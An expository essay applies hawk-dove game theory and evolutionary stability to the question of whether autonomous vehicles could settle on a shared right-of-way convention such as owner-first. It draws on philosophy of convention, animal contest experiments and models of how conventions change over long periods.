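# How stable right-of-way conventions could emerge among interacting autonomous agents

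## The problem of who goes first

When two vehicles meet on a street wide enough for one, one of them has to give way. A right-of-way convention is a shared rule about which one, such as "whoever reached the narrow part first goes through". Human drivers rely on law, habit and hand signals. Autonomous agents, which choose their own moves without a person directing each one, face the same problem when driverless cars meet on a narrow street, radios need the same channel, or trading programs pursue the same deal. Different companies often train these agents separately, and in many of the places where they meet, nobody is in charge. Robotaxis have already stopped nose to nose on real streets. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to study whether such agents could come to share a rule about who goes first and whether the rule would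 last. Philosophers and biologists worked on this question long before autonomous machines existed, mostly in studies of property and animal fighting.

### The contest

Suppose the two vehicles choose at the same moment whether to press on or yield, neither knowing the other's choice. Biologists call pressing on "hawk", yielding "dove", and a meeting of this kind a contest. Passing first is worth V = 4 to either vehicle, in some unit that covers both time and money. If one presses on and the other yields, the one that presses on gets 4 and the other gets 0.

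If both press on, they clash in the middle of the street. Chance decides which gets through, and the other loses C = 10 from the damage and the long reverse. Each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, an average of −3. If both yield, each loses d = 1 by waiting, and then chance decides who goes first, so each gets an average of 4/2 − 1 = 1. The table gives the payoff to the agent that chooses the row.

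| | Other presses on (hawk) | Other yields (dove) |
|---|---|---|
| **Press on (hawk)** | −3 | 4 |
| **Yield (dove)** | 0 | 1 |

The textbook hawk-dove game is the case d = 0, in which two doves share the prize without loss. That assumption doesn't hold on a road, where two cars that wait for each other both lose time.

An agent should press on if it is sure the other will yield, since it gets 4 instead of 1, and yield if it is sure the other will press on, since it gets 0 instead of −3. The best move is always the opposite of the other agent's, which is hard to arrange when both agents are built alike and reason alike.

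Let p be the probability that the other agent presses on. Pressing on then earns −3p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 7p, on average. Yielding earns 1 − p. The two are equal when 6p = 3, so p = 1/2. In general,

p = (V/2 + d) / (C/2 + d) = (2 + 1) / (5 + 1) = 1/2.

When the others press on less than half the time, pressing on has the higher payoff and more agents will do it. Above half, yielding has the higher payoff. The agents therefore settle at the mixed equilibrium, where they press on half the time. A quarter of meetings then end in a clash and another quarter in a standoff, and the average payoff is 0.5. If the agents could always arrange for exactly one to go, and each went first half the time, they would average 2, so clashes and standoffs lose them three quarters of the possible gain.

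The delay itself lowers the average payoff and makes clashes more common. With d = 0, the formula reduces to V/C, agents press on 40% of the time, 16% of meetings end in a clash and the average payoff is 1.2. A penalty for waiting makes yielding less attractive, so agents press on more often.

Two identical agents could earn more than 0.5 each by pressing on less often. If both press on with probability q, each earns an average of 1 + 2q − 6q², which peaks at about 1.17 when q = 1/6, still well short of 2. The arrangement would also be unstable, because an agent whose opponent presses on only one time in six would earn about 2.83 by pressing on and 0.83 by yielding. As long as nothing distinguishes the agents, every scheme available to them leaves some meetings in which both go or both wait.

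### Equilibrium and stability

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no agent could do better by changing its own strategy alone. The contest has three: one in which the first vehicle presses on and the second yields, one in which the roles are reversed, and a mixed equilibrium in which each vehicle chooses its move at random with a set probability. The first two are strict, meaning that an agent that deviates alone does worse. In the mixed equilibrium, both moves earn 0.5, so an agent that deviates alone loses nothing, and one might expect agents to drift away from it.

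Agents that cannot tell themselves apart may settle stably into pressing on at random half the time, even though one meeting in four then ends in a clash. This is an evolutionarily stable strategy, a term from biology for a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it. *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) gives two conditions for such a strategy. No alternative may earn more against the common strategy than the common strategy earns against itself, and any alternative that ties must earn less against its own kind than the common strategy earns against it. Randomising meets both conditions. A rare agent that always presses on ties with the randomisers at 0.5, but it earns −3 against its own kind, while a randomiser earns −1.5 against it. A rare agent that always yields also ties, but it earns 1 against its own kind, while a randomiser earns 2.5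 against it.

John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the concept in 1973 to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to serious injury. Their paper used a computer to compare strategies such as "retaliator", which fights dangerously only if the opponent does. Leimar and McNamara point out that this model differs from the hawk-dove game, which people often also credit to the paper.

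Two agents can decide who goes first by using a cue, which is a difference between them that both can perceive. On a narrow street, the obvious cue is who got there first. If every agent that arrives first (the owner) presses on and every agent that arrives second (the newcomer) yields, exactly one vehicle goes each time and the average payoff is 2. Biologists have proved that this owner-first rule is also evolutionarily stable.

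### What makes a rule a convention

Choosing which side of the road to drive on is an easier problem than the contest. Two cars approaching each other on a wide road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and neither driver cares which. Game theorists call this pure coordination. In the contest, one agent gets 4 and the other gets 0, and the agent that gets 0 would have preferred a different rule on that occasion. The economist Thomas Schelling arranged games along a spectrum from pure conflict to pure coordination. The contest lies between the two ends because both agents want to avoid a clash, but each wants the other to give way.

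The classic account of how people solve this problem is Hume's account of property. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, he argued that people come to leave one another in possession of what they hold because each sees that doing so is in their own interest, provided the others do the same. He called this a convention rather than a promise, since promises themselves rest on conventions. His example was two men who row a boat in time with each other without having promised to. He thought the rule about possession "arises gradually", as people repeatedly experience the inconvenience of breaking it and become confident that others have learned the same lesson. According to Waldron and Penner, in *Notes to Property and Ownership*, social philosophers often treat Hume's account as the model for conventions in general. However, the network models in *Convention and the Origins of Ownership*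 (2022) suggest that ownership is more common than would be expected if it were purely conventional.

Lewis's *Convention* (1969) turned Hume's idea into a definition. In its first version, a regularity in a population's behaviour is a convention when everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform on condition that the others do. One of his examples closely resembles the contest. In Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both parties rang back, or both waited, they were not reconnected. The residents came to follow a rule that the original caller rings back. Lewis thought it would have worked nearly as well for the called party to ring back, or the older of the two. The rule assigns different moves to different roles, as a right-of-way rule must.

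*Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view in philosophy. Applied strictly, though, it excludes owner-first. His final definition adds that the facts must be common knowledge (everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on) and that each party must want everyone else to conform as well. A newcomer that yields does not want the owner to conform, because the newcomer would get 1 instead of 0 if the owner yielded too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reports this objection, which the economist Robert Sugden raised, and notes that the fix is small, since possession rules count as conventions again once the clause about wanting others to conform is removed. The objection would also no longer apply if waiting in a standoff lowered each side's payoff by more than 2, because a newcomer would then gain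 nothing from an owner that yielded too.

In the wider sense, which is the useful one for right of way, a convention is a regularity that each agent follows because it expects the others to, where another regularity would also have worked. This expectation can be simple. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) showed that a population can learn to coordinate with no common knowledge and only a little rationality, if each player makes its best reply to a partial record of what others did before. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) restates Young's definition of a convention as a state in which everyone has played their part of one equilibrium, without randomising, for as long as anybody can remember. A trained program can meet that standard without holding beliefs about what other agents believe.

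### Conventions, laws and commands

Sugden (1989), in *Spontaneous Order*, doubted that British drivers keep left because the law tells them to. They often break other traffic laws, such as those on seat belts and windscreen wipers, and even drunk drivers, who risk heavy penalties, usually keep left. Lewis similarly argued that the American highway patrol's fines are superfluous when they agree with the convention, and that if everyone else drove on the left, he would too and accept the fine.

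An enforced law changes the payoffs in the contest. Suppose the police fine any newcomer that presses on. Pressing on against an agent that yields is worth 3 more than yielding, so a fine above 3 makes yielding the newcomer's best move whatever it expects the owner to do. A convention leaves the payoffs unchanged and works only through what each agent expects the other to do.

A dispatcher's command, "you first" to one car and "wait" to the other, settles only that meeting, so the dispatcher has to be there for the next. But conventions can begin as orders or agreements and outlast them. Lewis imagined four campers who agree once on who looks for firewood in which direction. Years later they have forgotten the agreement, and a replacement who never heard of it still walks north because no one else searches there. Similarly, engineers could write a rule into the first few fleets, and later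 fleets trained on the same streets could learn it from experience. The absence of a controller can therefore mean that nobody started the rule or merely that nobody has to maintain it, which is much easier to achieve.

### The argument for conventions without a controller

The case that autonomous agents could manage this by themselves comes down to five premises.

1. A clash costs more than yielding.
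2. Both sides perceive a cue that tells them apart.
3. Each learns to act on the cue.
4. They read the cue the same way.
5. Once most agents act on it, nobody gains by deviating.

If all five conditions hold, a right-of-way convention can arise and last without a controller, but the conditions don't determine which one. A newcomer-first convention, in which the owner yields, would do just as well mathematically.

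Premise 1 is easy to get wrong, even though it sounds obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the owner-first rule with a game in which two hawks get one half each and a dove that meets a hawk gets 0. With those payoffs, a newcomer does better by fighting than by yielding, so the rule is not an equilibrium. In the contest here, the premise holds while C is larger than V. Leimar and McNamara note that when the value of winning outweighs the harm of an injury, the stable strategy is always to fight. Newly emerged honeybee queens are in that position because at most one of them can inherit the colony, and they fight to the death.

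Premise 5 also follows largely from the payoffs. A newcomer that presses on when the owner does too gets −3 instead of 0, and an owner that yields when the newcomer does too gets 1 instead of 4. With these payoffs, an agent does better on average by following the rule as long as the other agent is more likely than not to follow it.

The premises about learning and reading the cue are the doubtful ones, because no payoff table can establish them. Sugden thought that perfectly rational players with no experience would lack the information to solve a game like this one, and that ordinary people manage because they have seen similar situations before. In *Spontaneous order*, Collins (2013) quotes Sugden's example of a bridge on his way to work that was too narrow for two vehicles, which is almost the same situation as the street. The first time Sugden met another driver there, he expected whichever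 car was closer to have priority, by analogy with "first come, first served", and he was right. He also described a Yorkshire fishing village where an unwritten rule about driftwood favoured whoever was first onto a stretch of shore after high tide. People carry such rules from one setting to another. It isn't obvious that two separately trained driving systems would have comparable rules to draw on, or that their rules would match.

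Experience can also mislead, because one precedent fits many rules. In an example from Lewis, he rang a friend yesterday, the line dropped, and he rang back. Today the friend rings him and the line drops again. The precedent could mean that Lewis should ring back, as he did last time, or that the friend should, as the original caller. On the narrow street, if a northbound car arrived first and went first, that precedent supports "first to arrive goes" and "northbound goes" equally well. Two agents could learn different rules from the same thousand meetings and discover the difference only when a southbound car arrives first.

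Agents that share a rule can still disagree about how it applies. Hume, in *Of the rules, which determine property*, retold an old story about two Greek colonies that each sent a messenger to claim a deserted city. The messengers raced, and the slower one, seeing that he would lose, threw his spear and fixed it in the gates before his rival arrived. Both colonies accepted that the first to take possession should have the city, but they quarrelled over who that was. Hume considered the dispute impossible to decide. Two cars face the same problem when each measures its own arrival as the earlier one, and they will clash if both follow owner-first to the letter.

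## Ownership as a way to settle contests

If every vehicle gives way to whichever reached the narrow part of a street first, arrival order alone decides who goes, even though arriving first doesn't make a vehicle heavier or its trip more urgent. Biologists call this kind of difference an uncorrelated asymmetry. Both sides can perceive it, but it doesn't affect what winning is worth to them or who would win a fight. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) distinguished it from differences in what the two sides stand to gain and from differences in fighting ability. Their standard case was a contest between the discoverer of a resource and a latecomer.

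They conceded that they could give no pure example, because almost any real difference has some effect on strength or payoffs. Even on the street, a car that is already halfway through has further to reverse, so it loses more by giving way. They analysed the pure case because it shows that newcomers could have reason to give way even if owners were no stronger or keener, although owners may well be.

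### The proof that owner-first is stable

Suppose every vehicle follows owner-first and is the owner in half of its meetings. If one vehicle with a different strategy joins them, the others always yield when it is the owner and press on when it is the newcomer.

| Strategy of the single vehicle | As owner | As newcomer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner-first | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Always press on | 4 | −3 | 0.5 |
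| Always yield | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Newcomer-first | 1 | −3 | −1 |

Randomising doesn't help either. A vehicle that presses on with probability a as owner and b as newcomer averages (1 + 3a − 3b)/2. This reaches its maximum of 2 only when a = 1 and b = 0, which is owner-first. Every alternative therefore averages strictly less, so owner-first is evolutionarily stable.

If the newcomer yields, the owner gets V by pressing on and V/2 − d by yielding, so pressing on is always better. If the owner presses on, the newcomer gets (V − C)/2 by also pressing on and 0 by yielding, so yielding is better as long as C is larger than V. The proof requires only premise 1 of the argument for conventions and a cue that both sides read correctly.

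The rule doesn't need the roles to be shared evenly. A vehicle that is the owner in only one meeting out of ten averages 0.4 by following the rule and −2.3 by always pressing on. *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games* (Yee, 2018) derives the same result for any chance of being the owner above zero, provided that the value of the prize and the cost of fighting stay fixed.

Swapping the roles in the same calculation shows that newcomer-first is also stable. Maynard Smith and Parker found that contests with an uncorrelated asymmetry typically have these two stable solutions. Newcomer-first is rare in nature, however, probably because owners tend to have at least a slight advantage.

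### Why random play stops being stable

Pressing on half the time was evolutionarily stable without a cue, but it no longer is once the agents can tell owner from newcomer. Selten (1988), in *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts*, a reprint of a 1980 paper, proved that a stable strategy can't involve randomising if two opponents always have different roles. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, gives a short proof of the sharper result that, with distinguishable roles, a strategy is evolutionarily stable exactly when it is a strict equilibrium.

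The reason is how a rare variant does against copies of itself. In the contest without a cue, a vehicle that always presses on incurs a penalty when it meets another like it, which keeps this variant rare.

Distinguishing owners from newcomers removes the penalty that a more aggressive variant would otherwise face when it meets its own kind. Suppose a population ignores roles and presses on half the time, and a variant appears that does the same as owner but always presses on as newcomer. Against the population, the variant averages 0.5, the same as everyone else. When two variants meet, the owner still randomises, so the newcomer does no worse than it would against any other opponent. Variants average −0.5 against each other, and a randomiser also averages −0.5 against a variant, so the variant has no disadvantage as it spreads.

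The same argument applies whenever two moves do equally well in one role, because a variant can switch moves in that role alone, and two variants will never use the new move against each other. A stable strategy therefore can't contain such ties. Since randomising is a best reply only when moves tie, it can't randomise either.

The drift soon reinforces itself. If newcomers press on 60% of the time, an owner gets −0.2 by pressing on and 0.4 by yielding, so owners yield more often, which makes pressing on even better for newcomers. A small group that follows owner-first can also invade directly. Its members average 0.5 against randomisers and 2 against each other, while randomisers average only 0.5 against either group.

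The theorem is encouraging for trained agents because it shows that a population that ignores a visible cue can be invaded by agents that use it. It does not show that training will produce such agents. If no training run produces a program that represents who arrived first, no agents using that cue will invade a population that randomises. The argument therefore needs a separate premise that agents learn to act on the cue.

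Misreading the cue also lowers payoffs. Maynard Smith and Parker noted that a cue can settle contests even if it predicts poorly who would win a fight, but that fights result when contestants misread it. Suppose each vehicle independently mistakes its role in one meeting out of ten. Then 9% of meetings end in a clash, another 9% end in a standoff, and the average payoff falls from 2 to 1.46. Following the rule is still each vehicle's best policy, because when a vehicle believes it is the owner, the other presses on only 18% of the time, well below the 50% at which it should yield.

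### When deference is a convention

Owners may win contests because agents follow an owner-first convention, which can be stable even when owners have no advantage. They may also win because they are stronger or have more to lose, and the payoffs give a rough idea of how much stronger they would have to be.

Suppose the owner wins a clash with probability x instead of one half. If the newcomer presses on, the owner's average payoff from also pressing on is 4x − 10(1 − x), or 14x − 10. This is above 0 when x is greater than 5/7, about 71%. Above that threshold, the owner should press on regardless of what it expects the newcomer to do, so the newcomer should yield and newcomer-first is no longer stable. The owner's advantage then explains the outcome without a convention. Below 71%, owner-first and newcomer-first both remain stable, and who gives way depends on what each side expects, even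 though the owner has an edge. A stronger motive has a similar effect. With even odds in a clash, an owner that values passing at more than 10 should press on regardless of what it expects the newcomer to do.

Apparent deference to owners can also be misleading. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, asked why an animal would approach an owner if convention had already decided the result. He answered that the newcomer is looking for a vacant territory or a weak owner. It provokes each owner into showing itself, leaves, and eventually fights the one it has the best chance of beating. An observer would record many quick victories for owners and only one real fight, in which ownership might have no effect on the outcome. Grafen distinguished "respect for ownership" from "respect for owners", and only the first is a convention that could settle right of way on a narrow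 street.

### The speckled wood butterfly

The best-known evidence for the owner-first convention came from speckled wood butterflies. Males wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. When another male flies in, the two spiral around each other for a few seconds and the newcomer leaves. The zoologist Nick Davies studied them near Oxford in the summer of 1976 and published the results in 1978. He described the work in an interview with Sridhar (2018), *Revisiting Davies 1978*.

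Davies first netted owners and kept them away. In every case, other males came down from the treetops and took over, so they had evidently wanted the patches. Next, he removed an owner, waited for a replacement to settle and released the original male. The replacement won every time, even when the original had held the patch for hours and the replacement for only a minute or two. This astonished Davies, who had worked on pied wagtails and expected an established owner to evict a recent arrival easily.

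The design was good because it tested the same male in both roles, and he won as owner and lost as newcomer. Time in a net might have weakened him, so Davies also released some owners onto empty patches, which they quickly reclaimed. This control is only partly reassuring because reclaiming an empty patch doesn't require beating another male.

Wickman and Wiklund (1983), in *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, later filmed males of the same species fighting over sunlit patches. Encounters averaged 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days, far longer than the brief flights that Davies saw. According to a review by Takeuchi (2016), *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?*, males in this study and later ones could leave a patch and retake it from a newcomer. Holding a patch also improved a male's chances of mating. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007),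 in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, let virgin females choose between a resident and a non-resident in a large enclosure with one sunlit patch, and the residents got about twice as many matings.

One proposed explanation for Davies's result was that a male sitting in the sun warms up and may fly better, while a male in a net cools down. Davies doubted this because the treetop males were in warm sunshine too. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, ruled out temperature after experiments on two populations that differed in appearance. They also concluded that residency wasn't an arbitrary cue in this species. In their view, the more aggressive males gradually accumulate as residents, and each victory makes them more likely to win again. A population could then appear to respect ownership when the owners were just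 the individuals that kept winning.

Two other studies point to differences between individuals. Leimar and McNamara describe an experiment in a large outdoor cage in which males that had recently met females near a territory were more motivated, so they persisted longer in contests and won more often. In *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly*, more active and exploratory males were more likely to win contests between inexperienced males when neither had a clear claim to ownership. Age and body form made little difference.

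Davies told Sridhar that he had been too quick to accept an arbitrary rule as the explanation. He now thinks his newcomers gave up because a sunlit patch wasn't worth a big fight. Patches, which he compared to seats on a bus, became vacant so often that most of the treetop males eventually got one.

This explains why the contests were short, but not why the owner was the one who stayed. Grafen had pointed out that vacancies common enough to make fighting pointless for a newcomer also make it pointless for the owner. Something else must determine which of them stays. Grafen thought an owner-first rule could still be stable for the speckled wood butterfly, because the patches were short-lived and new ones kept appearing. The later experiments count heavily against an arbitrary rule in the populations that Kemp and Wiklund studied, but they don't fully explain what Davies saw in his wood in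 1976.

Another possibility is that these encounters aren't contests. Butterflies have no teeth or claws, and Takeuchi argues that the males may not be able to tell the sex of another butterfly in flight. Each may be chasing the other in case it is a receptive female, until one gives up. If he is right, a clash does the butterflies very little harm, and the hawk-dove game doesn't describe their behavior well.

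### Roller beetles

Beetles that fight over food offer a cleaner comparison, because experimenters can match the opponents for size. For *Contests over reproductive resources in female roller beetles*, Chamorro-Florescano, Favila and Macías-Ordóñez (2017) staged 242 contests between females of a carrion-feeding species. They gave one female a ball of ground beef in a small dish, counted her as the owner once she had rolled it for 15 minutes, and then added a second female. They varied the females' relative size and whether each had bred before.

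Owners kept the ball in 110 contests and lost it in 65. In the other 67, the females cut the ball up and shared it. Owners therefore won about 63% of the contests that had a single winner. This is a real advantage, but owners would have won nearly all of these contests under a settled owner-first convention.

The owners' advantage also depended on size and breeding experience. Owners that were larger than their opponents won significantly more often than they lost or shared. When the two were about the same size, the owners' chances of winning, losing and sharing didn't differ significantly. Owners did better than chance against newcomers that had never bred, but not against experienced ones. The size-matched comparison rests on about 80 contests, which may have been too few to detect a modest effect of ownership, but a convention of deferring to owners would almost certainly have shown up.

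Sharing was a third option that the hawk-dove game leaves out. The female with the weaker prospects was usually the one to start cutting the ball, and owners smaller than their opponents did so especially often. The temptation to fight or bargain over a share may be weaker on the road, because a car can't use half of a narrow street the way an animal can eat half a ball of beef.

Leimar and McNamara reviewed fifty years of such research and concluded that owners do tend to win, mainly because they fight better or value the prize more. That seems right for wild animals, but it concerns what evolution has produced in creatures that differ in size, age and experience. It leaves open whether agents without such differences could learn a convention.

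### Mice that learned a rule

Choe, Byun and colleagues (2017), in *Mice in social conflict show rule-observance behavior enhancing long-term benefit*, addressed that question more directly. They fitted mice with small wireless headsets that stimulated a reward centre in the brain, trained each mouse alone in a maze with two arms, and then paired the mice. Both mice had to enter the central area to start a round, and a light marked the left or right arm at random. The first mouse to reach the marked arm received up to five seconds of stimulation, but the stimulation stopped at once if the other mouse came in. Each of the 19 pairs had one session of up to 40 rounds a day for 20 days.

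At first the mice competed for both arms. Over time many pairs divided them, so that one mouse took the reward when the left arm lit up and the other when the right arm did. The researchers counted a mouse as breaking this rule if it got to its partner's arm first or interrupted its partner's reward. By that measure, 23 of the 38 mice followed the rule more often than chance. Pairs that followed it more closely collected more stimulation in total, with a correlation of 0.73, and shared it more equally.

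Choe and colleagues also ran a version in which a second mouse could enter without stopping the stimulation. In the later sessions, both mice ended up in the marked arm in nearly every round. The restraint in the main experiment therefore depended on intrusion destroying the reward, as a clash on the street destroys much of the value of getting through.

Pairs of mice were aggressive in 57% of sessions when they competed for food pellets, compared with 8% when they competed for brain stimulation. Dominant mice also took more than their share of the pellets. The reason for the difference is unclear. The mice in the food trials were hungry, which raises the value of winning, but a late arrival also couldn't spoil a pellet the way it could cut off the stimulation. Either difference would make fighting more attractive in the hawk-dove game.

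The mouse rule has the main features of a convention. The light was random, so it had no connection with either mouse's strength, and the opposite division of the arms would have worked just as well. The mice learned the rule from experience within three weeks, though no one rewarded them for the division itself. The main limitation is that each mouse had the same partner throughout. Maynard Smith and Parker set aside cases where the opponents had met before, because each animal's behaviour might reflect its history with that rival. Robotaxis from different companies will often meet as strangers, and a private arrangement between two of them would be of little use to a third.

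### People and possessions

People extend rules about possession to strangers, and laboratory experiments have examined how they arrive at these rules. *Further Towards a Theory of the Emergence of Property* (Wilson, 2015) draws on several of these experiments. In the earliest, which Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson published in 2010, groups of eight participants controlled the production of two fictitious goods. The researchers removed a protection that an earlier version of the software had given to what each person produced and consumed, so participants had to decide for themselves whether to respect one another's goods.

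The participants could talk, and Wilson uses their conversations as his main evidence. He argues that people start with a largely unspoken sense of what is right, rather than deriving it from a rule of property, and put a rule into words when somebody violates it. He compares this to polite conversation, where few people could list all the rules but everyone notices a bore. Through their discussions, the participants sometimes reached a shared understanding of what is mine and what is yours, but not always.

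Wilson presents this as a challenge to economists who explain property by costs and benefits alone. His account is compatible with the stability proof, which takes the convention as given and concerns whether anyone would gain by leaving it. His account is more relevant to how people come to interpret a cue in the same way. His participants already shared a language and a lifetime of experience with ownership, much as Sugden already knew "first come, first served" when he reached his bridge. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that agents without such a background would find the same rule, and they suggest that the participants relied heavily on that background.

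### Separating a convention from an advantage

Researchers can test whether owners win by convention or because they have an advantage by having the same two individuals meet twice, swapping the roles of owner and intruder while keeping each one's strength and motivation the same. The stronger individual will win both times if strength decides the contest, but the winner will change if both follow an owner-first convention.

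The ethologist Hans Kummer came close to showing that ownership alone can settle a contest. He studied hamadryas baboons, whose males keep long-term possession of females. Maynard Smith and Parker describe how he put a male and an unfamiliar female together for 15 minutes while a second male watched. When the second male was let in, he avoided a conflict and left the female with the first. Kummer later repeated the procedure with a different female and the two males' roles reversed, and again the male who had been with her first kept her. A difference in strength can't explain both results. A difference in motivation might, because the first male had already put effort into forming a bond, although Maynard Smith and Parker thought this difference was slight.

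Another approach is to make both sides believe they are the owner. Lawrence Gilbert did this with male swallowtail butterflies, which hold hilltops where females come to mate. Maynard Smith and Parker report that he let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in darkness on its days off. After two weeks he released both on the same day, and they fought a long and damaging battle. Owner-first predicts such a fight when both sides claim to be the owner. But two weeks of possession could also have made each male value the hilltop more, so the result doesn't show whether the convention or the higher value caused the fight. Yee adds that Gilbert never published the study because a virus wiped out his butterflies before he could finish it.

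Experimenters can also vary strength and ownership independently and measure both effects. Umbers, Osborne and Keogh (2012), in *The Effects of Residency and Body Size on Contest Initiation and Outcome*, did so with tawny dragons, a territorial Australian lizard. Size, residency and starting the fight all affected which lizard won, and residency best predicted which lizard would start it. Animals in a real population can evidently defer to both ownership and strength, and counting how often owners win would not show how much each matters.

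Motive is the hardest thing to hold fixed in an animal, because possession itself may change how much the animal wants the prize. It is easier to control in software, where researchers can give two driving programs identical vehicles and the same payoff for getting through, clear their memories after each meeting, and change only which one arrives first. If the same program gets through whether it arrives first or second, the other is giving way to that program regardless of ownership.

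## Which convention a population adopts, and how it changes

The proof that owner-first is stable also works for newcomer-first, so the payoffs alone don't determine which convention a population will adopt. This matters most when two groups adopt different conventions and then start sharing streets.

### When the two conventions meet

Suppose a vehicle that follows owner-first meets one that follows newcomer-first. If the owner-first vehicle arrived first, both press on, because each vehicle's convention gives it priority. They clash and average −3 each. If the owner-first vehicle arrived second, both yield, and each gets 1 after the delay. Each case occurs half the time, so the overall average is −1 per vehicle.

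Vehicles with opposite conventions do worse when they meet than vehicles with no convention, because they always make the same move. Vehicles that ignore arrival order and press on half the time average 0.5, because they happen to make opposite moves in half their meetings.

Let x be the share of vehicles that follow owner-first, with the rest following newcomer-first, and suppose they meet at random. The average payoffs are:

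- owner-first: 2x − (1 − x) = 3x − 1
- newcomer-first: 2(1 − x) − x = 2 − 3x

The two payoffs are equal at x = 1/2, which is the tipping point. Above it, owner-first has the higher average payoff, and vehicles that learn from experience will move towards it. Below it, they will move towards newcomer-first. At 1/2, every vehicle averages 0.5, because owners and newcomers alike face an opponent that presses on half the time. A single vehicle would face the same odds if the others all played at random instead of being split evenly between two firm rules.

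If one company's owner-first cars make up 70% of the traffic and another company's newcomer-first cars make up the other 30%, the first company's cars average a payoff of 1.1 and the second's average −0.1. The smaller company therefore has a strong reason to switch to owner-first, which would also raise the larger company's average to 2.

A car's best rule depends on how common each rule is among the vehicles it meets. Suppose the smaller company's cars work mainly in one district, so that 60% of their meetings are with each other. Each car then averages 0.8 by keeping newcomer-first and would average 0.2 if it alone switched. Newcomer-first can therefore survive in that district, even though most cars in the city follow the other rule.

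### A stake for the owner

Owners often have a little more at stake than newcomers, like a car already halfway through the narrow part. Rory Smead and Patrick Forber represent this in *Convention and the Origins of Ownership* with a holder's stake, *a*. The owner gets a bonus of *a* in a clash and loses an extra *a* if it yields to a newcomer that presses on. The newcomer's payoffs stay the same.

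With this stake, owner-first averages 2x + (1 − x)(a/2 − 1) and newcomer-first averages (1 − x)(2 − a/2) − x. The two are equal when

x = (3 − a) / (6 − a).

With a = 0, the tipping point for owner-first is 50%, as before. With a = 1, it falls to 40%, so owner-first can take over even when it starts in the minority.

A large enough stake rules out newcomer-first altogether. When a newcomer presses on, the owner gets a − 3 by pressing on too and −a by yielding, so pressing on is better once a is above 1.5. Owners in a newcomer-first population would then start to resist, and newcomers would do better to yield to them, which leads to owner-first. The change is abrupt, since the tipping point between the two rules is still one third at a = 1.5. Above that value, newcomer-first fails because its own followers gain by pressing on in both roles.

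### How conventions change over long periods

Tipping points show what it takes to move a population from one convention to the other, but not how often this would happen without outside pressure. Foster and Young (1990) introduced stochastic stability, a concept that makes it possible to work this out. Young (1993) proved a general theorem for calculating which convention is stochastically stable, and Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, describes how the method works.

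In each period, one owner and one newcomer meet, and their moves go into a record of only the most recent meetings. Before choosing, each agent looks at a random sample of what agents in the other role did. It usually makes its best reply to that sample, but occasionally it chooses at random, from inattention or to try something out. Because any mistake is possible, the population can eventually get from any state to any other, so the share of time it spends in each state over the very long run doesn't depend on where it started. As mistakes become rarer, that time becomes concentrated in the convention that takes the most mistakes to leave, called the stochastically stable convention.

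Suppose each agent on the narrow street samples seven past moves and there is no stake. A newcomer in an owner-first population will press on if at least four of the seven owners in its sample yielded by mistake. Its move then enters the record and can influence other agents. Leaving the newcomer-first convention also takes four mistakes, so in the long run the population spends equal time under each convention.

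With a stake of a = 1, an owner does better to press on unless it expects newcomers to press on more than three quarters of the time. In a newcomer-first population, two mistaken yields by newcomers in a sample of seven are then enough to make an owner press on. Leaving owner-first still takes four mistakes. If agents err once in a hundred moves, the chance of two mistakes together is roughly one in ten thousand, and the chance of four is roughly one in a hundred million. So the population would spend nearly all its time in owner-first, even though both conventions are stable at this stake.

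The convention that lasts longest need not be the one with the highest payoff. Young notes that in simple coordination games, the option favoured in the long run is the one that is safer when an agent is unsure what others will do, even if everyone would have been better off with the other one.

The theory also predicts that a convention will persist for a long time with little visible change, then give way quickly once enough people have abandoned it. Young's examples include foot binding in China, which lasted for centuries and then almost disappeared within a generation.

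For autonomous vehicles, I would give more weight to where the population starts than to what happens in the very long run. Four mistakes have to happen close together before the population abandons owner-first, and this could take far longer than any fleet stays on the road. Mistakes are also independent in the model, whereas a software update can change thousands of cars on the same day. Such an update could push a population past a tipping point that individual errors would almost never reach.

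Groups that seldom meet can settle on different conventions by chance. Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, applied the theory to driving conventions in Europe. He also described the problem of mismatched standards on Australian railways. New South Wales and Victoria used different track gauges, so trains between Sydney and Melbourne had to make a mechanical switch.

Laboratory experiments show the same thing on a small scale. Young's 2015 review describes one by Centola and Baronchelli in which pairs of people saw a picture of a face and earned a reward if they gave it the same name. When people were paired only with their four nearest neighbours on a ring, a representative group had formed five local conventions by the tenth round. When any two players could be paired, more pairs failed to match at first, but one name had displaced all the others by round 24.

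Naming a face involves no conflict of interest, unlike deciding who goes first. Young also describes a bargaining experiment by Gallo in which interests did conflict. Groups of six buyers repeatedly divided 17 tokens with a programmed seller, and both sides got nothing if their demands added up to more than 17. In 11 of 13 trials, at least five buyers settled on the same demand, after an average of 33 rounds. That demand ranged from 9 to 14 tokens across trials. People can evidently reach a convention quickly even when it favours one side, but it is hard to predict which one.

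### Why owner-first is common in nature

Newcomer-first conventions are very rare in nature. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (2021) concludes that the basic hawk-dove game can't satisfactorily explain this rarity unless owners and newcomers also differ in some other way, such as how much they value the property.

A small difference may be enough. *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (Foley, Forber and colleagues, 2018) reports an argument by the philosopher Brian Skyrms that learners could come to favour owner-first strongly if owners fought slightly better or territory was worth slightly more to them. The street example shows how this might work. A stake of 0.2 moves the tipping point from 50% to about 48%, so a population that starts evenly divided will drift towards owner-first. Agents that have learned nothing yet and play at random start in the equivalent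 position.

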